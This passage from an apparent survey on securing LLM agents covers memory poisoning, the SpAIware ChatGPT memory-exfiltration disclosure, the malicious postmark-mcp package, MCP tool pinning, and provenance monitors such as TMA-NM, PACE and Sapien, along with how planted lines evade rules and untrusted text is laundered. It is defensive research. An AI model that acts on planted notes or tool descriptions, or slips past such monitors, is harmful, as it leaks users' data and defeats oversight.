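Better record-keeping alone wouldn't make AgentDojo suitable for testing whether the user approved an action, because the user sends one message at the start of each run and has no later turn in which to approve anything. In τ-bench, where agents converse with users, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a rule would catch.

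Rules worked better when the trace contained usable information about where data came from. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the user's account data. False alarms fell from 44.0 to 24.0 per cent of benign runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. There were only 25 benign banking runs, but false alarms also fell when they pooled 700 runs from many models.

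Under this rule, the monitor counted a payee as known if the name appeared in a field that looked like account data. An attacker can imitate that format, a weakness that a clean test doesn't reveal. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one such line in each run that the rule had flagged, the alarm disappeared in 94 per cent of banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99 per cent of runs.

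They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made. This blocked every planted line, because none of them answered a lookup. Detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool, or who can forge a lookup in the trace, could still get through.

None of the benchmarks contains real timestamps either, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "approval expires after 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, how far to trust that source, the session and any approval. The software that runs the tools has most of this information when it makes each call.

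The monitor's classification of tools also needs checking. In the first version of the study, the software looked for approvals by searching tool names for words and fragments, including "ack" for "acknowledge", which also matched unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a related error raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

### Rules that depend on uncertain judgements

A rule sometimes depends on a fact that only a classifier can estimate, such as whether a document contains personal data. If a monitor treats any probability above one half as "yes" and any other as "no", small risks can add up without triggering the rule.

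In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) instead calculate an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks the policy. In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file a, combines the result with file b, and sends both to an outside company. A classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that file a is sensitive and 0.2 that file b is. The redaction tool fails 10 per cent of the time. The message leaks sensitive material if file a is sensitive and redaction fails, or if file b is sensitive.

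If the three events were independent, the probability of a leak would be

> 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But they may not be independent. The redaction tool might fail only when a is sensitive, which raises the first part from 0.09 to 0.1. The leaks through a and through b might also never happen together, so that their probabilities simply add up:

> min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3

No relationship between the events can produce a higher value. If company policy blocks actions with a risk of 30 per cent or more, it blocks the message under the second calculation but allows it under the first.

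An exact calculation considers every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that keeps track only of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that

> true worst-case risk ≤ calculated risk

so the approximation may block too much but never understates the worst case.

On shell and tool-calling tasks, the approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. It flagged every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the chosen limit, as the theorem implies, with few unnecessary blocks. A simulation that assumed independence missed up to 40 per cent of such actions on the shell tasks. However, the experiment used randomly generated probabilities. It compared each method with the exact calculation but didn't measure how often real data leaked.

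The probabilistic bound is a weaker guarantee than Tether's theorems, which prove that certain things never happen for any sequence of calls the model could produce, provided the trusted computing base works. The bound permits a violation as long as its calculated probability stays below the limit. It also depends on measured failure rates. For example, if a redaction tool fails on none of 300 test documents, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but only for documents like those in the test.

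An attacker may supply documents of a different kind. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change the failure rates, but leave open how to ensure this. Nasr and colleagues' results against detectors make this a strong assumption for any classifier that reads a stranger's email. A hijacked agent could also exploit failures it didn't cause. If it can see the results, it could redact ten files and send only the one where redaction failed. The monitor would still assign that file the average risk, although the leak is certain.

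Long tasks cause a different problem. If an agent combines 20 files and each has a 5 per cent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive is 20 × 0.05 = 1, compared with about 64 per cent under independence. The monitor then has to block the action, even though each file was probably harmless. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound approaches 1 over long runs. Knowing how the errors are related would tighten it, but that relationship is hard to establish for an office assistant that reads new mail every day.

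## Protecting memory and tool definitions from manipulation

An office assistant that reads new mail every day may also take notes on it. Suppose the stranger's email introduces the company's new outside accountant and gives an address. Nothing leaves the company that day:

```
read_mail(today)
save_note("The user's accountant: stranger's address")
send_mail(to: manager, body: summary)
```

A week later, the user starts a new session and asks the assistant to send the payroll file to the accountant. The software loads the saved notes into the context, and the model takes the address from there:

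```
read_file(payroll)
send_mail(to: stranger, body: payroll file)
```

The second session contains no outside email, and the note reads like one of the user's own preferences. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in an agent's stored memory to steer later sessions.

Some of the earlier protections still work after a week, and others don't:

| Protection | Effect in the second session |
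|---|---|
| Directory rule | Blocks the message, unless the agent can edit the directory |
| Payroll folder outside the sandbox, or `read_file` withheld | Keeps the file out of reach |
| Recipient rule | Works if the policy contains the accountant's real address, fails if the software looks the address up in the notes |
| Trust rule | Fails if the note lost its "untrusted" label when the first session ended |
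| Planner that never reads mail | Fails if the software gives it the notes as trusted input |

Limits on what the assistant can access still hold when it reads saved notes, because they don't depend on how text got into the context. Protections that depend on labels hold only if the software stores the labels with the data. Dongol's condition for restoring an agent's tools in a new session is that the model keeps nothing from the old one. An assistant with a `save_note` tool fails this condition because it can carry text from one session to the next.

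### Memories and tools that change after approval

Agents also read from stores other than their notes. A document search may return a page that an outsider has edited. Coding agents read configuration files in the project folder, and anyone who can change the project can change those too. Attackers can also use tools to manipulate an agent, because tool descriptions enter the context and tool code runs whenever the agent calls it. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, including tools whose descriptions, code, servers or software libraries change after a security review.

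Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a disclosure by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a 2024 demonstration of a memory attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. A malicious website or document could plant instructions in the Memories feature, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. From then on, the app sent everything the user typed and every reply, including those in new conversations, to the attacker's server.

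*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that Memories was presumably a trusted source of the user's preferences, yet third-party content could write to it. The app could also contact any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it. OpenAI had introduced a check against data leaks through such connections in December 2023, but it ran separately in each app, and the macOS and Android apps later shipped with the old weakness.

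OpenAI treated the two failures differently. In May 2024, it closed Rehberger's report about planted memories as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He demonstrated the continuous leak in June, and OpenAI fixed it in September. The fix restored a limit on where data could go, but when Rehberger published his findings, a website could still plant false memories that could affect ChatGPT's answers.

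Tool poisoning can work without fooling the model. The Hacker News (2025) describes postmark-mcp, a package that lets agents send email and has the same name as a genuine tool from the email service Postmark. According to Koi Security, which discovered the problem, fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that copied every outgoing email to an outsider. The developer has since deleted the package from npm, the public registry that distributed it.

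A gateway that checked the agent's calls would have found nothing wrong, because the agent requested only a message to the manager, which the rule allowed. The tool's code then added another recipient. The directory rule relies on the mail code, which the attacker had written. A second check on recipients as mail leaves the company could still have caught the copy.

### Signed records

A signature can stop an outsider from inserting records directly into the store or altering those already there. In Leong's design, software attaches an HMAC, the kind of keyed code that macaroons use, to every legitimate record. Before a record enters the model's context, software outside the model recomputes the code and drops the record if the two codes don't match. It also drops records that are too old or that repeat a single-use number, so an attacker can't replay a genuine one.

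Leong tested this design together with limits on file deletion in 1,350 trials. In 750 of them, the record had a forged signature, altered content, an expired date, a reused number, or no signature. The monitor rejected all 750 before any model ran. Because the checks always give the same verdict on the same input, Leong presents this as a test of whether the code works as designed. It doesn't estimate how the monitor would fare against a determined attacker. In another round of tests, the monitor wrongly accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, a flaw that only someone able to sign records could have exploited.

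Leong's records also expired after 300 seconds. A note that has to last a week would need a much longer limit, which would give attackers more time to replay it. Signatures on individual records can't reveal that someone has deleted one. If the software signs only memory records, an attacker can still deliver the same text as fake tool output.

Checking the note's signature would not expose the false address. The office assistant saved the address itself, using its `save_note` tool, so the signature is genuine. The software would also have to record where the note's contents came from.

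### Authority that depends on origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a monitor that does this. Louck defines laundering as untrusted text losing the marks of its origin without approval from anyone trustworthy, and identifies three ways this can happen. The agent may summarise the text in its own words. A trusted tool may repeat it, for example when a contacts tool returns an address that the agent copied from an email. Or the attacker may plant several items that appear to confirm one another.

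The monitor, called TMA-NM, works in four steps:

1. When the agent saves something, the monitor records its origin from the channel it arrived on, never from what the text claims. Items from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions. Items from outside may not.
2. Anything derived from an untrusted item remains untrusted, including a summary by the agent and the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.
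3. Before a consequential action, the monitor checks where the important value came from, such as a recipient or an account number. If it came from an untrusted item, the action needs confirmation of that value from at least two independent trusted sources, or the user's approval.
4. The monitor records its decisions in a log that reveals later changes. This helps with audits but doesn't block anything.

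In the payroll example, the note inherits the email's untrusted origin. A week later, the monitor blocks the message to the stranger unless two trusted sources confirm the address or the user approves it. An approval covers one action with one exact recipient, so the agent can't change the address afterwards.

Louck's theorem compares this design with defences that judge a note by its content or by a record of how the agent derived it. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives item x, with untrusted < agent < trusted, and let λ be any sequence of the three kinds of laundering. A defence is malleable if, for some x and λ,

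> D(λ(x)) > D(x)

It is non-malleable if D(λ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every x and λ. The security requirement is that no item of untrusted origin drives a consequential action without the confirmations or approval in step 3. The theorem has three parts:

- Any defence that decides from content, or from a derivation record that depends on content, is malleable and violates the requirement in some run. In the run that proves it, the agent saves outside text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
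- If the monitor doesn't bind origin when the agent saves an item, some run violates the requirement.
- With origin binding and the rule in step 3, the defence is non-malleable and every run meets the requirement.

A program called TLC checked these claims by exploring every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. For the third part, this came to 3,270 states. TLC also started from every state that satisfies a certain condition, including states that no run reaches, and confirmed that every next step preserves the condition. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning works for any number of slots and sessions, but nobody has yet produced a fully machine-checked proof.

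The third part is less surprising than it sounds, because the model's rule for permitting an action is the security requirement itself. TLC adds evidence that no other step, such as paraphrasing, undermines the rule. The second part shows that this design needs origin binding, but it doesn't rule out every other design.

The protection depends almost entirely on the assumption that each item is labeled with its true origin when the agent saves it. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output still carries a trusted label. Louck argues that requiring two sources limits the damage from one compromised channel. However, the requirement applies only to values from untrusted items, so a false address directly from the compromised tool needs no confirmation.

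Louck then tested five kinds of defence with eight models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Trust scores based on content | 0 | 68 |
| Derivation records | 0 | 47 |
| Information-flow control that assumes clean memory | 84 | 68 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row is meant to represent systems such as CaMeL and FIDES when labels last only until the session ends. It doesn't show how those systems would perform if developers stored the labels with the notes.

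TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, but the user had to confirm those that relied only on outside information. Louck reproduced four published memory attacks, which succeeded 38.2 per cent of the time without a defence and in none of 1,152 trials with TMA-NM. The monitor keeps its own record of where information came from, so it also worked with Mem0, a memory system that rewrites what it stores.

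Another test gave the attacker control of some of the confirming sources. When two compromised sources shared an upstream provider, a monitor that counted them as independent allowed 67 per cent of attacks, while one that counted them as a single source allowed none. When the two compromised sources were independent, both monitors allowed 67 per cent of attacks.

The monitor also has to work out which note supplied a value. This is easy when the address in the call exactly matches the address in the note, but a model could assemble an address from fragments of several notes. Some of Louck's experiments compared text to find the source, but Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. Labels that travel with each value, as in CaMeL, would be more reliable.

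### Provenance gates for always-on agents

The assistants OpenClaw and Hermes Agent run continuously under their owner's account. In each, a single process handles messages, memory, scheduled jobs, shell commands and skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task). *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes attacks that enter through one of these parts and take effect later through another.

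Their main example resembles the accountant's note. An email recommends a daily "health check" and includes an outsider's web address, and the agent saves a summary. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent schedules a job that reports to the outsider, and the job runs without the agent. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this rule doesn't stop the attack because the owner asked for the job.

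OpenClaw marks outside content and adds a warning to the model's context. Despite the warning, an unnamed frontier model created the outsider's job in 19 of 20 trials. The trials were few and covered only one scenario, but the result is consistent with how such warnings have performed elsewhere.

Maloyan and Namiot propose a provenance gate outside the model. Every item carries a set of sources, each consisting of a channel, a person and a device, and a derived item inherits the sources of everything it came from. The text of a tool call counts as derived from everything in the model's context, so rewording the email doesn't remove its source. If S(a) is the set of sources behind a consequential action a, and T the set of sources the owner trusts, the gate permits a only if

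> S(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly a

The gate refuses an action if the origin of any input is unknown. An approval works once, expires, and covers the exact arguments and destination. It reaches the gate through a separate device that the model can't write to.

The design needs ten checkpoints. Five keep the sources up to date, for instance when a message arrives or the agent reads a note. The others check tool calls, shell commands, file changes, scheduled jobs and outgoing traffic. The theorem states that every action the gate allows has only trusted sources or matches an unused approval from the owner. It assumes that:

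- every read and write passes a checkpoint;
- only the intake software can set an item's original source;
- the gate has a complete list of the inputs to each action;
- approvals arrive only through the separate channel;
- nobody can forge an approval;
- the system durably records each approval's single-use number, so nobody can use it twice;
- no two different actions produce the same digital fingerprint.

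The proof is short and done by hand. Maloyan and Namiot have built five of the ten checkpoints, with 42 software tests, but have not yet measured how often attacks succeed or how much usefulness is lost in a deployed agent.

The gate could block a lot of useful work. Like the trust rule, it would block even the daily summary for the manager unless the owner approved it each time. Louck's monitor would let the summary through because the manager's address came from the user. The monitor is therefore more practical, but it can miss an influence that the stricter gate would catch.

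### Pinning a tool to an approved version

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that, under MCP, a user's consent attaches to a tool's name. A server can therefore keep the name and change the description, the arguments or anything else. The usual remedy is pinning, which ties the approval to one exact version. *ETDI* (2025), a proposed extension to MCP, does it in three steps:

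1. The tool's provider signs its definition, which includes the permissions it needs.
2. The agent's software verifies the signature, asks the user to approve those permissions, and stores the approved version.
3. If the definition changes, the provider must sign a new version, and the software asks the user again.

The drawback of pinning whole tool definitions is the number of approval requests. *SchemaCaps* (2026) calculates that updates to a collection of existing tools would require 2,004 new approvals, 807 of them for changes to only a description or title. Ignoring those changes would leave 1,197 approvals, but could miss an instruction injected into a tool's description.

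Another rule asks only if a tool starts to accept inputs that it previously rejected. If [S] is the set of inputs accepted under the old definition and [S′] the set under the new one, the software accepts an update automatically when

> [S′] ⊆ [S]

This is close to Progent's test for policy changes, and it reduces the number of approvals to 693. But it silently accepts 22 updates that would require user approval under the more detailed analysis in *SchemaCaps*, including 7 classified there as increasing the tool's power. The *SchemaCaps* analysis ignores descriptions, so it would miss a change in a tool's behaviour if the server edited only the description. Full pinning would require approval for that edit.

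Deployed software often misses changes to a tool after it has been approved. *SchemaCaps* tested what happened when a server widened an approved file-reading tool during a session but kept its name and description. MCP's Python library sent the widened call, and the scanner mcp-scan gave no warning because its fingerprint covered only the description.

Even a complete fingerprint of a tool's definition doesn't cover the code behind it, which is where the harmful line was in the postmark-mcp case. Pinning the package would have kept existing users on the fifteenth version until they chose to update, but anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the user has no copy of the code to pin.

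### Why a review in advance is not enough

Pinning preserves whatever the user approved, so its value depends on the review before approval. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) argues that such a review often can't justify removing the check on later calls.

One example is a mail skill that combines code with written instructions. The code always calls `send_email(body)`, and the instructions tell the model how to write the body. A harmless version has the model fill in a fixed template, while a malicious version has it copy a password from the context. Because the code and interface are identical, reviewing only those cannot distinguish the two versions.

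Let J(K) be the judgement a review reaches on skill K, and suppose that a gate g uses only this judgement to decide whether to keep checking the skill's messages. Then

> J(safe) = J(leaking) ⇒ g(safe) = g(leaking)

If the gate never stops checking a skill that can leak, it has to keep checking both versions. The theorem assumes that the review can't distinguish the two versions and that the attacker can create a situation in which the malicious one leaks. It doesn't cover a reviewer who reads the instructions and notices the password request. But the attacker also writes the instructions and may word them so that the reviewer misses the change in meaning.

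PACE therefore checks every call just before it runs, when the arguments, the data already read and the user's request are all available. It first freezes the arguments so they can't change after the check. A path check then looks for routes by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect, and proposes where to cut them. An effect check compares the call's concrete effects with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request. Finally, PACE enforces the decision and records the outcome for the next call.

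This scheme treats stored notes and tool results as untrusted, and text from the model can't add permissions. The false address for the accountant would therefore not authorise a message to the stranger.

Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE. The certified version, PACE-C, applies both the path check and the effect check to the call that finally runs. The experiments used PACE-P, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it, and can repair some calls without checking them again. The guarantee about cutting paths therefore doesn't cover every call in the experiments. Neither version guarantees noninterference, and both cover only the data routes and effects that PACE's tool descriptions represent.

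To find out which parts matter, Li and colleagues ran 1,167 test cases with every combination of the two checks and a third part, boundary adaptation, which mainly prevents needless refusals. They used a single model, Qwen-3.8-27B. The table shows some of the results, as percentages, on five agent-security benchmarks.

| Measure | No defence | Path check only | Effect check only | Boundary adaptation only | All three |
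|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 37.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Successful attacks, PASB | 41.4 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 0.0 |
| Successful attacks, MSB | 24.8 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Usefulness score, AgentDojo | 76.8 | 13.6 | 64.6 | 76.8 | 67.2 |
| Usefulness score, AgentDyn | 66.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Refusals, MCPTox | 42.2 | 78.4 | 99.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

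The effect check provided most of the security. The path check also stopped the AgentDojo attacks, but largely by preventing the agent from doing much. Some smaller combinations matched the full system's security on individual benchmarks, and Li and colleagues found no security benefit unique to the full system.

PACE-P reduced usefulness by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but halved it on the AgentDyn cases in this experiment. In a separate test, an automated search tried to make the agent take 30 actions that the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded 21 times without a defence and never against PACE-P. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as 11 per cent.

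### Valid records and unwanted deletions

The rest of Leong's experiment tested what happens after a genuine record reaches the model. In 300 trials, a properly signed record from a tool contained an instruction to delete files. The tool was a confused deputy because it had permission to sign records and passed on an attacker's text. Software outside the model checked each requested deletion against a token that permitted deletions in one temporary folder.

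In half of these trials, the software held no token and denied all 123 attempted deletions. In the other half, it had a valid token, and the monitor blocked all 83 of the models' attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a link inside the folder that pointed outside it, so a check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed them. No file outside a token's scope disappeared in any of the 1,350 trials.

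When the record contained a request to delete files inside the permitted folder, 31 of 42 trials ended in deletion. A rerun with a higher limit on output length raised this to 36, because the original limit had cut off some of Claude's responses. Nobody has replicated the work independently, but the result doesn't depend on a subtle measurement. The signature was genuine, the token was valid and the files were in the permitted folder, so the monitor allowed the deletions, as its policy specified.

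The other defences have the same limit. Authentication establishes where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is correct. Under *ETDI*, the publisher of postmark-mcp could have validly signed version 1.0.16. Louck's monitor gives full authority to a note from the user, even if the user mistyped the accountant's address or copied it from a forged letter. To stop the 31 deletions, Leong's policy would have had to specify which files in the folder the user wanted to keep.

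## Writing the policy and checking that it says what was meant

A policy can protect the files a user wants to keep only if someone has written down which files those are. The same applies to people. Suppose the user does want the payroll file sent to an outside accountant, while the stranger's email sits in the same inbox. The monitor has to tell these two calls apart:

```
send_mail(to: accountant, attachment: payroll)
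send_mail(to: stranger, attachment: payroll)
```

The directory rule blocks mail to both the accountant and the stranger because neither works for the company, while a rule that allows outside mail permits both. A monitor that enforces either rule perfectly still makes the wrong decision about one of them. The policy needs to contain the accountant's address or name a source for it that the stranger can't change.

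### Who writes the policy

| Source of the rule | Who can make a mistake | How an attacker might influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fixed rules | The developer, who doesn't know who the accountant is | An email can't change them, but an attacker can look for gaps |
| Administrator's rules | The administrator, who may enter a wrong address or leave an old one in place | By persuading the administrator to change an address |
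| Rules a model derives from the user's request | The user, by being vague, or the model, by misreading | By getting text into what the model reads |
| Approvals during the task | The person approving | By making a harmful request look routine |

Fixed rules suit an agent with one job. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a general assistant has no developer who could set the policy for each task, only a user who may know nothing about security. They suggest having a model ask the user about gaps in a request, such as which accountant they mean. Approval requests also leave the decision to a person, but approval fatigue makes the answers less reliable as requests accumulate.

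*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules by hand. Each rule has three parts, which for the payroll file could be:

- *Trigger:* the agent calls `send_mail` with the payroll file attached.
- *Predicate:* the recipient isn't the accountant's listed address.
- *Enforcement:* ask the user before sending.

Another enforcement option is to have the agent re-examine what it has done, which brings back a model-side check.

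*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and every hazardous action by embodied agents, which control robots or simulated bodies. Rules that a model wrote in AgentSpec's rule language did less well. For these rules, *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent on embodied agents, which means that nearly everything they flagged was a real hazard, but they missed about 29 per cent of the hazards.

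### Generating a policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposes having a model write a new policy for each request. The model reads only trusted material, such as what the user typed, and ordinary code enforces the policy. The contents of an email that arrives during the task therefore can't change the policy.

Sapien, developed mainly at Google, extends this idea to sequences of calls. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, drafts a policy, and then checks its own draft. Suppose the office assistant also has a contacts tool. A policy for the accountant's request might look like this:

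```
find_contact(role="accountant")@c .
send_mail(to=PREDICATE(is_accountant), attachment="payroll")

def is_accountant(to):
    return to == c.result.address
```

The dot means "then", and `@c` stores the result of the first call. The agent has to look up the accountant first, and can then send the file only to the address it found. The stranger's email can't alter this rule. But if the agent copied the stranger's address into the contacts last week, the rule will accept that address.

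Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measured how much harm such policies still allow. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The table gives the percentage of attacks the policies ruled out. The ranges cover four models. The figures for Toolathlon, the benchmark of long procedures, come from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

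| Benchmark | Attacks | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 949 | 82.7–86.8 | 93.2–95.2 |
| Toolathlon | 212 | 32.4 | 64.6 |

So the generated policies allowed about 5 to 7 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks and 35 per cent of the Toolathlon attacks. Not all of this is due to mistakes by the policy-writing model, because the researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks to use the same tools and data as the user's task. In one attack, the agent compiles interview feedback and changes a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation. Even a rule that specifies the exact files and recipients can't prevent that change.

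A Sapien policy can ask a second model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The second model may be fooled, so Tiffany and colleagues assumed in the security test that it always answered yes. Its answer can only further restrict what the rest of the policy permits.

Agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a policy than without one. Some failures came from guesses about data the policy-writing model hadn't been given. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database entry was "London Luxury".

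Sapien doesn't check the user's request, and a vague request produces a broad policy. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, Sapien generates the rest of the policy from that list once the agent has fetched it. Anyone who can edit the list can then influence that part of the policy. The design also assumes that tools behave as documented, so a poisoned tool description could mislead the model that writes the rules.

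### Compiling rules from a written policy

Companies often have a written policy already. NOMOS, from the company Corners, has a model translate each sentence of such a document into candidate rules, then uses ordinary code to check the candidates for structural defects that would stop them from working. It found defects in 36.7 per cent of the 79 candidates from an airline policy and 13.2 per cent of the 53 from a retail policy.

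One sentence in the retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past this step.

Other mistakes produce a rule that runs but means the wrong thing. NOMOS turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule that bans requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The structural checks missed the error, but Yu and colleagues caught it when they replayed recorded conversations and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

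A rule that is too permissive is harder to notice, because nothing stops working. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model asked to write access rules in a single step got 62.5 per cent of prohibitions wrong. Many of these policies passed the syntax checks but prohibited nothing. The model also left out the ownership condition in 60 per cent of the rules that needed one, an error that turns "employees may read their own payslips" into "employees may read payslips". These figures come from the weak baseline that the paper's method is meant to beat, so they probably overstate how often a careful pipeline fails.

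Yu and colleagues also compared NOMOS with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the problem is much like telling the accountant from the stranger. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. Progent derives its policy from the request, which doesn't include an account number, so the policy can't specify the recipient. Progent let 16 of 288 attacks succeed, 12 of them in two bill-paying tasks where the request didn't include the account number.

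NOMOS instead used a rule from the bank's written policy, under which the agent may pay only accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. No payment reached the attacker's account. But the rule blocked payment of the legitimate bill, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of the 288 runs, the injection led the agent to pay someone already in the history, which the rule allows.

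A similar rule for payroll might let the agent send the file to anyone the user has emailed before. The rule would block sending it to the stranger and allow sending it to the accountant, but it would also allow sending it to every customer and supplier the user has emailed.

### When a rule agrees with the request

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for a correct translation. Let N be the policy in ordinary language and P its formal version. They should agree on every authorisation decision:

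> for every state s the system can reach and every action a, N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

The monitor allows harmful actions if P permits something that N forbids, and it blocks legitimate work if P forbids something that N permits. The rule from the bank's policy had both faults, at least if N is what the user wanted.

Nobody can check the criterion directly, because N doesn't always have a definite answer. For example, it's unclear whether "send payroll to the accountant" covers last year's file or a reply to the accountant's colleague. A person would probably ask. A program trying to decide has to interpret the sentence, and its interpretation may be wrong too. The paper therefore divides the problem into three open parts.

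*Grounding* means specifying what the policy's words refer to. The policy needs definitions of terms such as "accountant" or "trusted site" and a list of the possible actions before anyone can check whether N and P agree.

*Checkability* concerns comparing a sentence with a formula. Even with fixed definitions, an automatic comparison is only probably right. Restricting both the sentence and the formula might make it more dependable, for instance by having users fill in a form with a file, a recipient and an expiry date.

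*Synthesis* is the translation from N to P. The paper calls for translators that come with a bound on how far P can differ from N and that can update P as the task changes. Sapien and NOMOS measure some of their errors on benchmarks, but neither provides such a bound.

The word "sensitive" shows why grounding is hard. A monitor receives a function call such as `send_mail(to, body)`, and no argument states whether the body is sensitive. Whether it is sensitive may also depend on the recipient, since the accountant should see the payroll file but a customer shouldn't. Someone has to replace "sensitive" with something the monitor can test, such as a label on each file and a list of permitted readers.

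The same act can also look different at different interfaces. An agent might share a file through the mail tool, a web form or a shell command. An operating system can leave some rules to the software above it. For example, the kernel can control files while the browser controls which website receives a cookie. Agents turn a broad request into low-level calls, with no layer in between where a rule about "sharing" would naturally go.

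For now, people check a policy mostly by reading its rules and testing them. *Environment Steering* (2026) used a model to write data-flow rules for each task, and the researchers checked them by hand. The paper acknowledges that some rules may still be too strict, too loose or missing. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. It recommends test scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules, and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately changes a rule to see whether any test fails.

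### From a hazard to a formal rule

Users don't always mention the harms they want to avoid. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore begins by identifying what could go wrong. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering method used in aviation, to look for dangerous interactions between parts that may each be working correctly.

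Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. The user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and reveals what the appointment is for in an email to colleagues. No attacker is involved. The analysis turns this hazard into a rule in five steps:

1. *Identify who is affected.* Here this means the user and the other people invited to events.
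2. *Find what they could lose.* The user values privacy, so one possible loss is the disclosure of private information.
3. *Find the behaviour that could cause the loss.* The agent might put private information in an email.
4. *State a requirement.* Emails about a change may include only an event's time, place, title and description. They may not include private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it.
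5. *Write a specification.* An event's details are private to people not invited to it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. Each `send_email` call must exclude data that is private to its recipient.

A monitor with suitable labels can enforce the fifth step. Bob isn't invited to the appointment, so its title can't go to him.

The specification doesn't quite match the requirement, though. Suppose the user writes the medical reason in the description of Bob's own meeting. The specification lets Bob read that description because he is invited to the meeting. The requirement is unclear on this case, because it permits descriptions but forbids personal reasons.

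The specification may also block too much. The new time of Bob's meeting depends on when the appointment is, so under strict label tracking even an email that gives only the new time counts as private. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, or asking the user to confirm.

One proposal sorts rules into four kinds: flows the monitor always blocks, flows it requires, flows it allows without asking, and flows that need confirmation. To supply the labels, MCP servers would have to declare what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. If a label is marked "unsure", the monitor can ask the user.

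A program called Alloy searched a model of this design for violations. It quickly found a private detail leaking into an email when the rules were left out, but found no violation when they were included, and the rules still allowed harmless runs. The search covered only runs up to a fixed length, and Doshi and colleagues had yet to build the monitor for real agents. They also limit the method to agents with a narrow job, because it is hard to say precisely what a general assistant must never do.

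### Where specification, verification and enforcement break

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, mostly of ways to specify, verify or enforce limits on what agents do. They conclude that specification is the bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. 96.1 per cent of the translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time. If a translation is wrong, a proof based on it gives false assurance.

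Those percentages don't estimate the error rate of a system like Sapien. GPT-4o is an old model, and the benchmark covers planning problems rather than permissions. The benchmark also requires each translation to be equivalent to the correct answer, while a policy that isn't equivalent can still block most attacks.

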